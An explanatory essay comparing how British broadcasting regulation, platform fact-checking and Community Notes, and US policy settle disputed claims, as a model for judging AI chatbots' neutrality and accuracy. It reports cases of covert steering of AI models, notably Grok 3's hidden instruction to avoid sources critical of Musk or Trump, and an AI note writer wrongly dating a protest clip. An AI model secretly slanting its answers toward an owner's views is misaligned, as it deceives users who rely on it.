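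In "due impartiality", "due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so the two sides don't need equal time. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) adds that broadcasters needn't always present a view that is "inconsistent with established fact". They also can't include an opposing view merely so that the presenter can dismiss it. Ofcom has no numerical standard of proof, but it warns newsrooms to be careful about making unequivocal statements on matters open to interpretation, such as ambiguous statistics.

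Broadcasters deciding whether an issue is settled should consider whether it is scientifically established and whether established political parties or major scientific institutions appear to dispute it. Ofcom gives the science behind man-made global warming as an example of a broadly settled matter. Under this test, a large party could help to reopen a scientific question just by denying the answer.

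Deciding that an issue is settled, even correctly, can exempt programmes that deny it from impartiality rules. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary that attacked climate science. Ofcom decided that the science was no longer a matter of political controversy, so the impartiality rules didn't apply to the parts of the programme that denied it. The due accuracy rule didn't apply to those parts either, because it covers only news. The impartiality rules applied only to the last part, about climate policy in poor countries, where Channel 4 had broken them.

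The accuracy rule did apply ten years later, when the former chancellor Nigel Lawson told BBC radio's *Today* programme that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous decade. Prosser describes how leading scientists complained and Ofcom found that the BBC had broken the rule by not challenging him enough. AI providers could learn from both cases that if a model's rules drop the requirement of balance because they treat a question as settled, they need to require accuracy instead.

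Anyone can complain to Ofcom about a programme, though complaints about the BBC normally have to go to the BBC first. Ofcom checks complaints against the Code, investigates some of them and publishes its findings. It can order a correction, fine the broadcaster or revoke its licence. The Code requires broadcasters to correct significant mistakes in news quickly, but a contested case can take months. In February 2025, BBC2 showed a documentary without disclosing important facts about its narrator's family. Ofcom ordered the channel to broadcast a statement of its findings, due on 17 November, nine months after the programme (Ofcom, *Decision*, 2025).

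Most complaints have no such visible result. Ofcom's *Weekly audience report* (2026) for 14 to 20 July lists 2,868 complaints about three programmes on the channel GB News. Ofcom says such numbers don't indicate how serious an issue is, which is reasonable because campaigns can produce complaints in bulk. Banatvala, Ofcom's first director of standards, objects in *How Ofcom let GB News corrupt British media* that Ofcom no longer explains why it rejects thousands of cases. Without reasons, viewers can't tell whether a complaint was weak or the regulator has relaxed its standards.

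### GB News in court

GB News employs about a dozen politicians as presenters, including Nigel Farage, and has twice taken Ofcom to court over its rules. The first case concerned a show hosted by Jacob Rees-Mogg, then a Conservative MP. Ofcom had ruled that he had acted as a newsreader, which its Broadcasting Code forbids politicians to do in news programmes except in unusual circumstances. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two of Ofcom's decisions. It held that a programme can't be both news and current affairs, and that the ban covers only news programmes. Ofcom then withdrew three more decisions against the channel (Ofcom, 2025).

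Ofcom proposed extending the ban to every type of programme, but most broadcasters wanted to keep the existing wording. In October 2025, Ofcom left the rule unchanged and revised its guidance. If an MP presents news within another kind of programme, Ofcom will now probably consider that when judging whether the news was impartial (Ofcom, 2025).

In *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*, Barnett (2026) calls the line between news and current affairs "entirely contrived". He cites Banatvala and another former Ofcom executive, Stewart Purvis, who analysed a week of GB News's evening programmes and found that 39 of the 42 subjects covered were news events of the day. A channel can therefore avoid the strictest rules by presenting the news as a discussion.

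In the second case, GB News challenged a fine from Ofcom and lost. In February 2024, a few months before a general election, the channel had broadcast an hour-long programme in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister. Ofcom received more than 500 complaints, found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform" and fined the channel £100,000. GB News replied that it had planned programmes with other party leaders, and that Labour had put its own on hold when Ofcom announced the investigation. On 4 December 2026 the High Court upheld Ofcom's decision. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) quotes the judge as saying, "There was no plan B." GB News is considering an appeal.

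The ruling came 1,026 days after the broadcast, when Sunak had been out of office for more than two years. In *A fine old mess*, Stanley (2026) treats the case as an example of how the legal process can delay regulation. Part of the delay was justified because Ofcom held back its penalty decision during the election. The right to challenge a regulator in court also protects broadcasters when the regulator is wrong, as Ofcom was in the Rees-Mogg case.

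Ofcom is under pressure from several directions. In July 2026 the campaign group Good Law Project took it to court for not acting against another channel, TalkTV (Barber, *Good Law Project is taking Ofcom to court*, 2026). The government told Parliament in 2025 that it "does not intervene in Ofcom's operational decisions" (Parallel Parliament, *Climate Change*, 2025). By October 2026 ministers were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who present programmes on GB News (Mortimer, *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News*, 2026). Parliament is entitled to change the law, but the regulator's independence matters a great deal when a governing party is considering tougher rules for a channel that employs its opponents.

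That same month, an MP asked Ofcom's new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, whether the regulator was too lenient with GB News. Barnett recounts that Cheshire encouraged two of the critics to set up "a left-wing version". That would provide balance across channels, but the law requires each channel to be balanced. With AI, a government could likewise ask every model to be even-handed or hope that users compare Grok with ChatGPT.

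### What would carry over from broadcasting

Providers could adopt "due" impartiality without a regulator. It lets a model weigh views by the evidence, and OpenAI's rules already use similar language. The British distinction between news and other programmes would work badly for models, because they often can't tell who is asking. A question about whether crime has risen under a city's mayor could come from a voter, a student or a novelist.

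Balancing views across a series of programmes doesn't work for private conversations either. Ofcom won't normally let a broadcaster balance a programme at 8 p.m. with another at 3 a.m., because the same people probably won't watch both. A chatbot that gives one user the left-wing case and another the right-wing case has the same fault, even if its answers are balanced on average.

Correcting errors is one of the few things a provider could do better than a broadcaster. BBC2 can't tell who watched a misleading documentary, and some of those viewers will miss the correction. A provider that stores conversations could find the users who received a wrong answer and show them the right one, though it would have to search their private chats.

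Complaints would be much less effective against chatbots than against broadcasters. More than 500 people could complain about the Sunak programme because they had all seen the same thing. A chatbot user sees one answer and can't tell whether it was a fluke or part of a pattern. A regulator would have to collect answers itself and, because models answer partly at random, repeat each question many times. If a model gives a partisan reply 2% of the time, a regulator needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). It would also have to work far faster than Ofcom, which took 1,026 days with GB News, because providers replace their models several times in that period.

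The ban on owners' opinions would address cases like Musk's overnight change to Grok in 2025. Enforcing it requires working out the owner's views, which Ofcom does by looking at the available evidence of what they "could reasonably be held to be". That is easy with Musk, who posts his opinions on X every day, but an owner who kept quiet about politics could bias a model's answers with much less risk of getting caught.

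## How do online platforms settle disputed claims?

Social media companies deal with posts by billions of people, while a court hears one case at a time and a broadcaster is responsible only for its own programmes. Most social media companies would rather not decide which posts are true, and they have handed parts of that job to professional fact-checkers, their own users and outside review bodies.

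### Fact-checking at Meta

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016, a month after Zuckerberg wrote that the company should be cautious about becoming an arbiter of truth. The fact-checkers judged whether a post was accurate, and Facebook decided what to do about it.

The programme still works this way outside the United States, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*. Software and user reports flag suspicious posts, and Meta may show these lower in people's feeds before anyone has checked them. Fact-checkers can also pick posts themselves. They may call sources or consult public data before choosing one of six ratings.

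| Rating | What Meta does to the post |
|---|---|
| False or Altered | Adds a notice and shows it to far fewer people |
| Partly False | Adds a notice and reduces its reach by less |
| Missing Context | Adds a notice with more information |
| Satire or True | Adds no label and no penalty |

Meta's software applies the same treatment to near-identical copies. It generally leaves posts alone if they make a similar claim in different words, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. Accounts that repeatedly share posts rated False or Altered also reach fewer people, and may lose the ability to earn money from their content.

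A publisher can therefore lose much of its audience because of one fact-checker's verdict. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explained that a publisher could dispute the rating or offer a correction, and would regain its reach if the fact-checker agreed. But the publisher had to appeal to the same organisation that had made the rating.

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, calls the decision a "sop to the Trump administration", which took office two weeks later. Mantzarlis used to run the fact-checkers' international network, so he isn't neutral, but the timing supports his claim.

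The charge of bias is hard to test. PolitiFact, one of Meta's American partners, has rated Republicans' statements false about three times as often as Democrats', according to research cited in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026). As with the gap in Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts on X, this difference doesn't by itself show bias, especially since fact-checkers choose which statements to check.

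In the US, Meta now relies on notes written by users. Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under its old programme. Both claims can be true if users mostly write notes on posts other than those AFP debunked. The debunked posts they missed included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

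Elsewhere, Meta reportedly renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 but gave them less money. In August, under pressure from the EU, Meta and TikTok agreed to fact-check claims about Spain's border at Ceuta, where nearly 100 people had died after a surge in July (Stanciuc's *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (2026)). A month later, Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending professional fact-checking there (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)).

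### How X decides which notes to display

Meta's system follows the example of X's Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021. Volunteers rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses bridging rather than a simple vote count, which means that it favours notes approved by people who usually disagree.

To do this, a program tries to predict every rating with a formula:

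predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous raters are in general. The program calculates the viewpoints as numbers from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. In practice, negative numbers correspond to left-leaning raters and positive numbers to right-leaning ones. If a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the program predicts approval. The note's helpfulness is the approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. X displays the note if this score is high enough, and its published rules have long set the basic threshold at 0.40.

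The program chooses values that keep both its squared errors and a penalty for large values small. The penalty adds 0.15 times the square of each of the constant, the leniency and the helpfulness, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. So when shared politics could explain the approval, the program tends to attribute the approval to politics rather than give the note a high score.

Suppose Lena has a viewpoint of −1 and Rob of +1, the constant is 0.3, and neither rater is especially lenient or strict. If both rate a note as helpful, the note's viewpoint can't explain both ratings, because any viewpoint that made Rob like the note more would make Lena like it less. The program picks the helpfulness *h* that minimises 2 × (1 − 0.3 − *h*)² + 0.15*h*², which is 0.65. The same calculation gives much lower scores when the approval comes from only one side.

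| Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena and Rob both say helpful | 0 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Rob says helpful, Lena says not helpful | 0.49 | 0.19 | No |
| Rob and a like-minded friend say helpful | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |
| Rob and eight like-minded friends say helpful, Lena says not helpful | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |

In the last row, 90% of the raters approve of the note, but its score is almost the same as when Rob and Lena split evenly. In reality, two ratings would never be enough, because a note effectively needs at least ten, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's team.

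Bridging makes it hard for one party's supporters to take over the system, but it measures agreement rather than truth. The two often coincide. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But if most right-leaning raters reject a note saying that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, X won't display it, however good its sources.

A single left–right scale also describes political divisions in some countries poorly. Meta's Oversight Board, a review body the company funds, warned about this in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Where religion, language and caste all divide people, two majority groups that disagree about politics might still agree on a misleading note about a minority.

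### Effect, delay and coverage

Notes seem to reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) estimates from 237,677 chains of reposts that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62.0% on average, and that the odds of an author deleting the post roughly doubled. Another study, cited by Miller and colleagues, found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions an analysis by some of the same researchers that found no effect on engagement.

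The larger problem is delay. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, and an average of 6.25 hours for a post to get half of its reposts. If the remaining reposts keep halving every 6.25 hours, only about 13% are still to come when the note appears (0.5 raised to the power 18.1/6.25). A 62% cut in that remainder would prevent about 8% of all reposts. This is a rough estimate, since some posts spread for days and some notes arrive within an hour, but it explains how notes can greatly reduce later reposts and still prevent little of the total spread.

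X displayed only 10.0% of the 437,396 notes in a 2026 study by Chuai and colleagues, which covers notes up to mid-2024. Of those displayed, 30.2% later disappeared, leaving about 7% of all notes up. Notes can disappear because X keeps recalculating their scores as ratings come in. Once a note is public, people tend to vote for or against it according to whether they share its writer's views. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear.

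Notes are less likely to be rated helpful in languages with few notes. In languages with more than 1,000 notes, raters found 10.9% of notes helpful on average, but only 5.83% in Polish, according to *Community Notes* (2025). Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no notes rated helpful.

Reusing notes could reduce the delay. Arora and colleagues took 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026 and looked for the same claims on Bluesky, a rival network. They found 916 matching posts, and X already had a helpful note on the claim when 48% of them went up. They also built an automatic system to find such matches, but only 72.6% of its matches were right. One typical mistake was attaching a note about a particular celebrity to a post about an unnamed man. The same difficulty arises whenever a chatbot applies a published fact-check to a question worded slightly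 differently.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes, though people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested one such program on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare the program's 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

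Raters preferred the AI's notes, by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI's language more neutral and its sources better. The AI's notes did well on posts about health and conspiracy theories but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

Yet X displayed only 13.07% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. AI writers could work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and the scoring program's penalty keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly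 higher (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in how many would have been displayed was too small to distinguish from chance. Li and Bakker were testing their own program, so the results may not apply to other AI writers.

AI has since come to write a much larger share of notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that AI wrote 5% to 10% of the notes displayed to the public in November 2025. By June 2026, one program run by X's own team, which uses versions of Grok, wrote 52% of displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI began writing them, though in early 2026 Grok's answers still far outnumbered displayed notes on the posts that people asked it about.

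Human raters can stop a bad AI note from appearing officially, but not from spreading. In October 2025 an AI writer wrongly claimed that a news clip of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted.

The rules for AI writers also affect which disputes get notes. X lets a developer submit 50 notes a day if the share rated helpful exceeds the share rated unhelpful by 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the gap is 20 points. This discourages spam, but it also rewards developers for avoiding subjects on which left and right are unlikely to agree. X's own program uses a model to predict which posts will earn a displayed note and skips most of the rest. On the largest list of candidate posts, the program would consider the posts behind 73.4% of successful human notes without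 this filter and 55.8% with it.

One company now owns the platform, the chatbot that people ask about posts, and the program that writes most of the displayed notes. Grok could make the same mistake in its answer and in its note, but only the note needs anyone's approval, and that approval must come from people who disagree with each other.

### Review bodies

Volunteers and fact-checkers judge a post's claims, while review bodies mostly judge whether the platform treated the post properly. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, has taken cases since 2020, and users who have lost an appeal within Meta can ask it to review the decision.

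Meta's Oversight Board can hear only a tiny share of the appeals it receives. According to its annual report for 2022, it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and issued 12 full decisions, nine of which overturned Meta's. That 75% reversal rate is a poor measure of how often Meta is wrong, because the Board chooses hard cases that raise wider questions.

Meta has to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy advice (Engadget, *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*, 2025). In November 2025 Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes abroad, but not whether notes were a good replacement for fact-checking. In March 2026 the Board advised leaving out countries in crisis or with a history of large disinformation networks, and holding off in repressive ones until Meta could show that it protected the people who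 write notes.

Meta replied in *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the recommendation "in part". In September it began tests in 16 countries, including Nicaragua, whose government has jailed journalists. The Board had asked for testing before any launch, so the tests don't necessarily contradict its advice. But a day after Meta's announcement, the Board urged it not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, though Meta isn't bound to follow either this advice or the recommendation.

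European users have rights that don't depend on Meta's choices. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or reduces its reach for breaking the law or the platform's rules must normally tell the author why. The explanation must include the facts behind the decision, the rule it relied on, whether software was involved and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives the author at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and software alone can't decide the complaint. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

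Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute over a platform's moderation decision to an independent body certified by a national regulator, whether they posted the content or reported it. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to accept the result, and the user can still go to court. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People with weak cases probably give up earlier, so the platforms' overall error rate is likely much lower than 52%.

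Replacing fact-checks with notes may weaken these rights. A False rating reduces a post's reach, so its author can probably demand reasons and complain. Meta doesn't reduce a post's reach for having a note, and a note by itself probably isn't a restriction under the Act. An author who thinks a note is wrong may have to rely on other users to vote it down.

### Four kinds of arbiter compared

The table applies the eight questions about courts and broadcasters to platforms and AI providers as well. The broadcasting column describes British rules.

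| Question | Courts | Broadcasters | Platforms | AI providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which disputes may the arbiter take? | Cases within its legal powers | Any subject it chooses to cover | Claims in users' posts | Almost anything a user asks |
| Who gets a hearing? | Both sides | People with significant views, on major controversies | Raters with opposing views, or sources the fact-checker calls | Only the user |
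| What counts as evidence? | Testimony and documents that the rules allow | Reporting that is duly accurate | Public data, interviews and linked sources | Training text and web pages |
| How strong must the evidence be? | A stated standard of proof | No number, but "due" accuracy | The fact-checker's judgement, or agreement across viewpoints | Rarely specified |
| Does the arbiter give reasons? | Yes, usually in writing | Ofcom does, for breaches it finds | A fact-check or note, plus a statement of reasons in the EU | The model may, but they may not explain its answer |
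| Who can appeal? | The losing party | Viewers can complain, and broadcasters can go to court | The author, and in the EU also whoever reported the post | The user can object in the chat, but absent people can't |
| How does it correct errors? | A higher court overturns the judgment | A correction on air | A new rating, or the note disappears | A new model, prompt or source, usually without telling past users |
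| Who can remove it or put pressure on it? | Politicians, within legal limits | Owners, Ofcom and Parliament | Owners, advertisers and governments | Owners, customers and governments |

The main difference between the last two columns is that a platform acts on a public post with an identifiable author, while a chatbot writes its own answer in private. Suppose a woman in Madrid posts that her local hospital has stopped vaccinating children, and a fact-checker wrongly rates the post False. Meta notifies her, and she has a reason to complain. Her followers can see the label, and a journalist can phone the hospital.

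Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether a hospital still vaccinates children, and it wrongly tells him no. The hospital has the strongest reason to object but doesn't know about the conversation. The man has no reason to complain because he believes the answer. A right of appeal would help neither of them unless someone else found the error.

Bridging has a similar problem. Ten people with different politics can rate the same note, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader.

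## May governments require neutral or truthful answers?

People who would object to a chatbot's answer rarely see it. A government could test models on their behalf and penalise providers whose answers are false or slanted, but officials would then have to decide which answers are true or neutral. The US government has been moving in this direction since July 2025, first through the AI it buys and then through consumer protection law.

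### What the government buys

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be a neutral, nonpartisan tool, so its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

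Many people would accept those principles, but the order's examples of bias come from only one side of politics. They include "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) point out in a joint comment on a later proposal. A model with an acknowledged slant might still qualify, because the order lets vendors comply by disclosing their ideological judgements, for example by showing the agency the system prompt.

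In a December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where feasible. Vendors have to supply basic documentation and give users a way to report bad answers, and agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. The memorandum sets no score that counts as neutral, so each agency has to judge for itself. Under the order, a vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem can lose the contract and be charged for removing the model.

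This is the least controversial part of US policy, because a government can generally choose what it buys. Even the three advocacy groups concede that the order "may well be permissible" for that purpose. A tax office that answers citizens' questions through a chatbot has good reason to want a nonpartisan one. The order could still affect the public if a provider trained one model to satisfy the government and sold it to everyone. The provider might avoid that by using a separate system prompt for agencies.

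### The FTC's argument

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, mainly aimed to stop states from regulating AI in different ways. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). On 1 July 2026 it announced a proposed statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI, which its commissioners had approved 2–0 (FTC, 2026).

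The FTC relies on Section 5 of its founding act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if it is material, meaning that it affects the consumer's decisions. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out how the agency applies this to AI:

1. Providers advertise accuracy. Anthropic has called Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI has called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". By selling such systems as tools for solving problems, providers also imply that they aim for the best answer their technology and budget allow.
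2. Users believe this and rely on the answers. The FTC cites a figure, taken from a Forbes column, that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking.
3. A provider secretly steers its model towards another aim, for example by training it to correct "historical injustices" in the facts.
4. Users then get something other than what the provider led them to expect, which deceives them.

Suppose a company advertises its model as accurate but, because its owner supports a $15 minimum wage, trains it to say that the policy would eliminate no jobs. Under the FTC's theory, the company is deceiving its users. The theory doesn't cover errors that come from technical limits. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks don't raise issues for the FTC either.

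The company could also keep its slant and disclose it. A line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and the further the model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

The FTC uses the same theory against state laws. Its main target is a Colorado law on AI and discrimination, which takes effect in January 2027. The FTC argues that companies might distort accurate outputs to avoid liability under the law, and that complying with a state law does not excuse deceiving consumers. It says federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law.

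Colorado's law covers systems that materially influence decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing, and excludes those not intended for such uses, so it has little to do with chatbots' answers on politics. The ACLU (2026) argues that anti-discrimination law regulates what companies do and doesn't compel false outputs. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a *Public Comment* for the libertarian Cato Institute, side with the FTC on this point. They think such laws push companies to add caveats to lawful speech or withhold it.

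A policy statement can't override a state law by itself, because it only describes how an agency reads the law and plans to enforce it. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce a policy statement on internet access against the cable company Comcast, and a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010.

The FTC received more than 300 comments on its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) by the 31 July deadline. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal on 31 August, and the agency doesn't appear to have issued a final version since.

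### The conservative complaint

Most of the comments were critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, but some asked for strong rules. America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy "in full". It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral truths, and that buyers of a product advertised as reliable don't expect that.

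This complaint has some basis. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that was plainly wrong. OpenAI's models have also leaned left in several tests. People in Westwood and colleagues' study preferred neutral answers, so many users would probably object to a hidden slant.

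The evidence that companies *programmed* a political slant is much weaker. Even Gab's conservative chatbot, Arya, leaned left in the Washington Post's test, so at least some of the lean probably comes from the training text and ratings.

Grok 3's hidden instruction to avoid sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation is the clearest known case of secret steering. Yet CyberScoop reports that the FTC's proposal mentions neither Musk nor xAI and cites Grok only for its advertising, while Anthropic appears in more than half a dozen footnotes. The episode fits the FTC's theory better than the agency's own examples do, because xAI was advertising the model as "maximally truth-seeking" at the time. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

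Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation see this as evidence that the FTC would enforce its policy unequally. They add that the Defense Department gave xAI a $200 million contract shortly after Grok praised Hitler. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts of the same size that summer, which weakens the comparison. But in February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its products, in a dispute that also concerned limits on military use. A company in that position could reasonably doubt that the FTC would treat it like xAI.

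### Accurate compared with what?

The three groups' main technical objection is that companies have no unaltered model to suppress. Post-training always requires people to decide which answers are better, so an order to stop steering makes little sense, because there would be no product without it.

This is correct about models as a whole, but it doesn't defeat the FTC's case. The groups accept that individual claims in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate. A company that trained its model to say Trump won in 2020 would have made it less accurate on that question, even though there was no neutral original model.

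The harder problem is who would decide which answers are true. The White House declared in April 2025 that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official, had "falsely and baselessly" denied that the 2020 election was rigged. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", but the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses in 2025 and concluded that the best evidence shows no link. If the FTC took its facts from the rest of the government, it could treat correct answers on both subjects as ideological distortions.

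The FTC could reply that its theory is about hidden aims, so it doesn't need a view on vaccines. If internal messages showed that a company believed one thing and trained its model to say another, the FTC could prove deception without deciding who was right. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, reject this kind of defence, arguing that the agency "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity". Their objection applies to the proposal as written, since a developer who corrects "historical injustices" may sincerely believe that the corrected version is more accurate. It is much weaker against a rule limited to answers the company itself believed were false.

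Critics also doubt that users expect what the FTC assumes. Sayyed (2026) argues that when a promise is only implied, the agency's own policy requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers understood it that way. The proposal cites no survey showing that they did. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal names no deceived consumer. This objection matters less, because the FTC needs to show only that a practice is likely to mislead, as Free Press (2026), which also opposes the proposal, acknowledges. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by CyberScoop, say that providers already publish disclaimers, which would make deception hard to prove.

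The agency has also declined to judge such promises before. In 2004 activists asked it to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, refused, because he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Szóka and colleagues add that in 1910 the Encyclopaedia Britannica promised readers the "sum of human knowledge". Lawyers call claims like these, and probably "truth-seeking" too, puffery, meaning boasts too vague to verify.

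Other claims about accuracy are easy to check. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. In an independent test on general writing, the tool was right only 53% of the time. The FTC could show that the advertisement was misleading without taking a position on anything the tool's users had written.

### What the First Amendment protects

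The First Amendment restricts governments rather than private companies, so OpenAI can slant ChatGPT's answers without violating anyone's constitutional rights, but a government that orders OpenAI to remove the slant may violate the company's First Amendment rights.

The most important precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision. Texas had barred large social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, arguing that the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts but made clear that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. The majority wrote that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance" of private speech, even if the existing balance is poor.

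Szóka and colleagues think this settles the FTC's case, because a provider deciding how its model should answer resembles an editor. The comparison is strongest for written instructions, such as OpenAI's rule on objectivity. OpenAI's staff chose the words of that rule, and a government that rewrote it would be replacing their judgement with its own. The comparison is weaker for a particular sentence the model produces about the minimum wage, because nobody at the company wrote or approved it.

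Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's answers. The majority in *Moody* didn't decide whether it protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether a company keeps its protection if it lets an AI decide what to remove. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide, that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. Users may have a separate argument, since the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, including information the government considers false.

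Product advice gets less legal protection than answers to political questions. If a chatbot recommends a mattress because the manufacturer secretly paid for the recommendation, the FTC can treat the answer as a hidden advertisement. An answer about abortion isn't an advertisement, even in a paid product, because it doesn't promote anything for sale.

The FTC's offer to accept disclosure raises its own constitutional problem. Courts let the government require companies to publish "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A system prompt might qualify because the text already exists. A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy probably wouldn't, since most companies would deny that it was true. A company couldn't solve this by dropping accuracy claims from its advertising, because the FTC thinks that selling a problem-solving tool already implies a promise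 of accuracy.

### Pressure without a ruling

A rule that would fail in court can still change what models say. The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". It says only that forcing a model to put one ideological objective above all else crosses that line. The International Center for Law and Economics complained in a comment quoted by CyberScoop that the FTC's statement "offers little practical guidance". Even a provider certain of winning has to pay for an investigation, while hedging an answer about race or immigration costs it almost nothing.

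Americans call this kind of official pressure jawboning. For example, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and told them it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that its threats were an unconstitutional form of censorship.

AI providers face similar incentives. Apple reportedly changed its training instructions about Trump's supporters after his second inauguration, though no known law required it to. In February 2026 the FTC warned Apple that its choice of stories for Apple News might deceive users, according to Inserra and colleagues. They expect providers to follow the views of whichever administration is in power. A later FTC could decide, for example, that answers affirming transgender people's identities are the accurate ones.

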